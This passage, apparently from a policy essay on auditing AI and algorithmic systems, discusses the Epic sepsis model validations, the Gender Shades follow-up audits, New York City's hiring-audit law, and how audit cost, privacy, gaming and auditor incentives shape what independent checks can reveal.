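Singh said Epic had used a definition of sepsis that wasn't clinically meaningful; he didn't accuse the company of miscalculating. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had data from 405,000 patient encounters, but more data wouldn't have corrected the definition. An outsider was useful here mainly because they chose a different standard.

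Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the study had skipped the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before using the program. This objection is partly fair, because performance varies between hospitals and the 0.63 figure came from only one health system. But hospitals commonly install such tools without validating them.

Epic later released a new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Some of the researchers had also worked on the 2021 study.

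| Version | AUC reported by Epic | AUC found by outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 (one health system, 2021); 0.65–0.84 (four, 2026) |
| New | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 (four, 2026) |

This time the outside results were consistent with the developer's, so independent checks can also support a company's claims. The new version beat the old one at every site. It still raised many false alarms. Depending on the site, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. The AUC was lower, at 0.72 to 0.83, when Wong and colleagues judged each prediction during a visit separately instead of the visit as a whole. Many studies of such programs judge them patient by patient, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital that saw only the figures for whole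 visits might expect the individual alerts to be more reliable than they are.

The 2021 study may have influenced Epic's improved version, which adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had started work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the study appeared. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old version, compared with 95 that used the new one. Nobody has shown that the new version saves more lives, because the 2026 study wasn't designed to measure deaths.

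### Three companies named in an audit

Older research on face analysis gives better evidence that an audit can change a product. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a test of how well software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men's faces from women's. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

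*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the companies' later products. All three had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

The difference suggests that naming companies had an effect. But the first round didn't include Amazon or Kairos, so we can't tell how much they had improved without being named. The improvement was also on a single task, and may not have carried over to others, such as matching two photographs of one person.

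IBM tested its own software and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside researchers found 16.97%. IBM had counted only results in which the software was more than 99% confident. This left out the faces most likely to cause mistakes and made the result look much better, as excluding difficult cases did with the Social Security Administration's phone calls.

### Other audits and their effects

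*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a Dutch case in which people affected by an algorithm obtained recourse. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gave outside auditors the data and documentation for its risk-profiling algorithm, and the auditors found that the algorithm discriminated. The agency's cooperation mattered because auditors often face obstacles such as restricted data, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025).

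*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States has found safety problems in AI models that the developers then addressed before release.

A bad audit result doesn't always have much effect. The New York City Comptroller audited the police department's use of ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, and found that it identified actual shootings only 13% of the time. More than 160 American cities continued to use it.

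Repeated tests can reveal changes that a company hasn't announced, which a one-off test can't do. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeatedly tested how models from OpenAI and DeepSeek handled sensitive topics during the summer of 2025. It confirmed some announced changes and found others that the companies hadn't mentioned.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether auditing AI systems, or making companies report incidents, reduces errors. One reason may be that researchers would also have to measure errors in unaudited systems for comparison, which would require access to systems whose operators had not agreed to an audit.

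### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required some employers to commission yearly independent audits of software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. The auditor has to compare how often the software selects people of different sexes and races, and the employer has to post a summary online. These bias audits don't count wrongly rejected applicants, but the law is still a useful test of whether compulsory audits produce public information.

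Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 students to search for the audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found audits from 18 of 391 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Even among the 267 employers with New York vacancies at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

The rest may not have broken the law, which covers software only if an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each judges for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that broke the law from one that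 had no duty to post anything.

The published audits were also suspiciously favourable. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, yet people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, hiring tools fall below it. Several auditors also said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

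Missing data can improve the ratios too. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software selects 50 men and 45 women. The ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. The software also rejects another 50 applicants, who didn't state their sex. If those 50 were all women, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the true ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 public audits they could find and concluded that tools that seemed to pass could often be below 0.8 once missing data were taken into account.

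A team of six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the audits because the city has no central collection. Some employers and auditors also posted each new audit at the old one's web address, erasing the earlier results. A job applicant would have little chance of finding and comparing the audits.

New York State's Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had found one problem in the 32 published audits it examined, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. Enforcement also relied on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department agreed to most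 of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

The department had no financial interest in the employers' results and could read the same audits as the Comptroller. It still missed most of the possible problems, partly because it didn't use its own workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology office. A monitor therefore needs competence as well as independence and access.

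### Privacy and the cost to small operators

The most serious objection to outside sampling is that strangers would read private conversations. Removing names reduces the risk, but Sidhu and colleagues note that concerns about re-identification remain even when an organisation uses pseudonyms or aggregates its data. The 2026 sepsis study used a safer design, in which each health system analysed its own patients' data and the researchers combined only the results.

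That design works when the operator has capable staff whom others trust to follow a common method. If the operator lacks such staff, an outside auditor can grade a small random sample on the operator's premises. For a chatbot that gives a million answers, the 1,825 from the earlier sampling example are less than 0.2%. The operator's own staff or software may already read some of these conversations, so the extra intrusion is limited. But no design fully removes the conflict between privacy and a representative sample. The auditor will still read a few people's medical or financial questions without their specific agreement, and a sample restricted to people who agree may be biased.

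Cost is a bigger problem for small operators than for large ones, because the required sample shrinks much more slowly than the service. If a clinic's AI scribe writes 2,000 notes a year and gets about 5% wrong, an expert would have to check about 955 notes to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. At five minutes each, this takes 80 hours. The service with a million answers is 500 times as large but needs only about 152 hours for the same precision.

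The clinic could accept a margin of two points and check 372 notes in 31 hours. Or several clinics with the same scribe could share the cost of one audit. But a shared audit can hide local differences. The sepsis program's performance, for example, varied considerably between health systems. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to pay for a large shared audit and each clinic to check a small sample of its own notes. Checks are also cheaper when the records already exist. The Michigan researchers studied 77,000 adults using risk scores that the hospital had stored during normal care.

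Reporting incidents may cost less than sampling. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reporting can be relatively cheap for companies and governments, especially with short electronic forms. Unlike sampling, though, incident reports don't give an error rate.

Some operators will respond by no longer using the software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that New York's law led some employers to do this even without enforcement. It is hard to tell whether applicants benefited, because that depends on how these employers chose people instead, and no law requires employers to publish bias figures for human recruiters.

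### Gaming the test and paying the auditor

If an auditor uses a fixed set of published questions, a company can tune its system to them. Fresh random samples of real outputs are much less vulnerable to this, because a company can do well on them only by making fewer errors on ordinary requests, or by making errors that the graders don't notice. Raji and Buolamwini reduced the problem in their repeat test by withholding the test images from the companies, although a company could still have trained its software on similar faces.

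A dishonest company could also alter the sample. This would be harder if the auditor drew the sample directly from the logs and compared some of the records with copies that users have kept. Goyal and colleagues' simulations suggest that a substituted response is difficult to detect from the response alone, so an auditor who has reason to suspect tampering needs deeper access.

Auditors paid by the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient. Wright and colleagues cite research on companies and third-party auditors that reported false air pollution data. New York's employers choose and pay their own auditors. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every company, assign auditors at random and recheck some of their work. The auditors would then have less reason to please the company, and the rechecks would catch careless as well as biased work.

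Audits also need clear standards. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act differed widely in method and technical depth. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on software for analysing DNA evidence, warns of "audit washing", where an audit meets the formal standard but lends credibility to an inadequate system. A rule that requires an audit without setting clear standards for it could therefore leave the public worse informed than no rule, because people may take the audit as proof that the system works.

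### Too many reports, and the price of honesty

A monitor that invites reports from the public may receive many poor ones, as curl's maintainers did. Automated monitoring inside companies has the same problem, because staff have to check each alert. A standard report form would help, but random sampling avoids the problem because the auditor decides in advance how many outputs to check. Sampling would miss most rare faults, though, so finding those still requires reports and people to read them.

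The hardest objection to answer is that publishing error rates can punish companies for measuring honestly. Suppose one chatbot operator checks a random sample and announces that 5% of its answers are wrong, while a competitor with a 10% error rate does no checks and publishes nothing. Customers may well choose the competitor. New York's employers face a similar incentive. The fine for not posting an audit is at most $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 a year, while a posted audit with bad results could help someone win a discrimination case worth much more, so an employer's lawyers might reasonably advise it not to post one.

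A voluntary scheme can't solve this. It would help to require every comparable operator to take part, and to have the auditor use one method and publish all the results together. Operators then couldn't stay silent, and none would look bad merely for having checked for errors. Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up suggests that comparing several named companies can also encourage them to improve.

A law could also limit the use of an honestly reported error rate as evidence in court, at least until the company has had time to fix the problem. But people harmed by the errors might then find it harder to get compensation, and a company could use the protection to delay expensive repairs.
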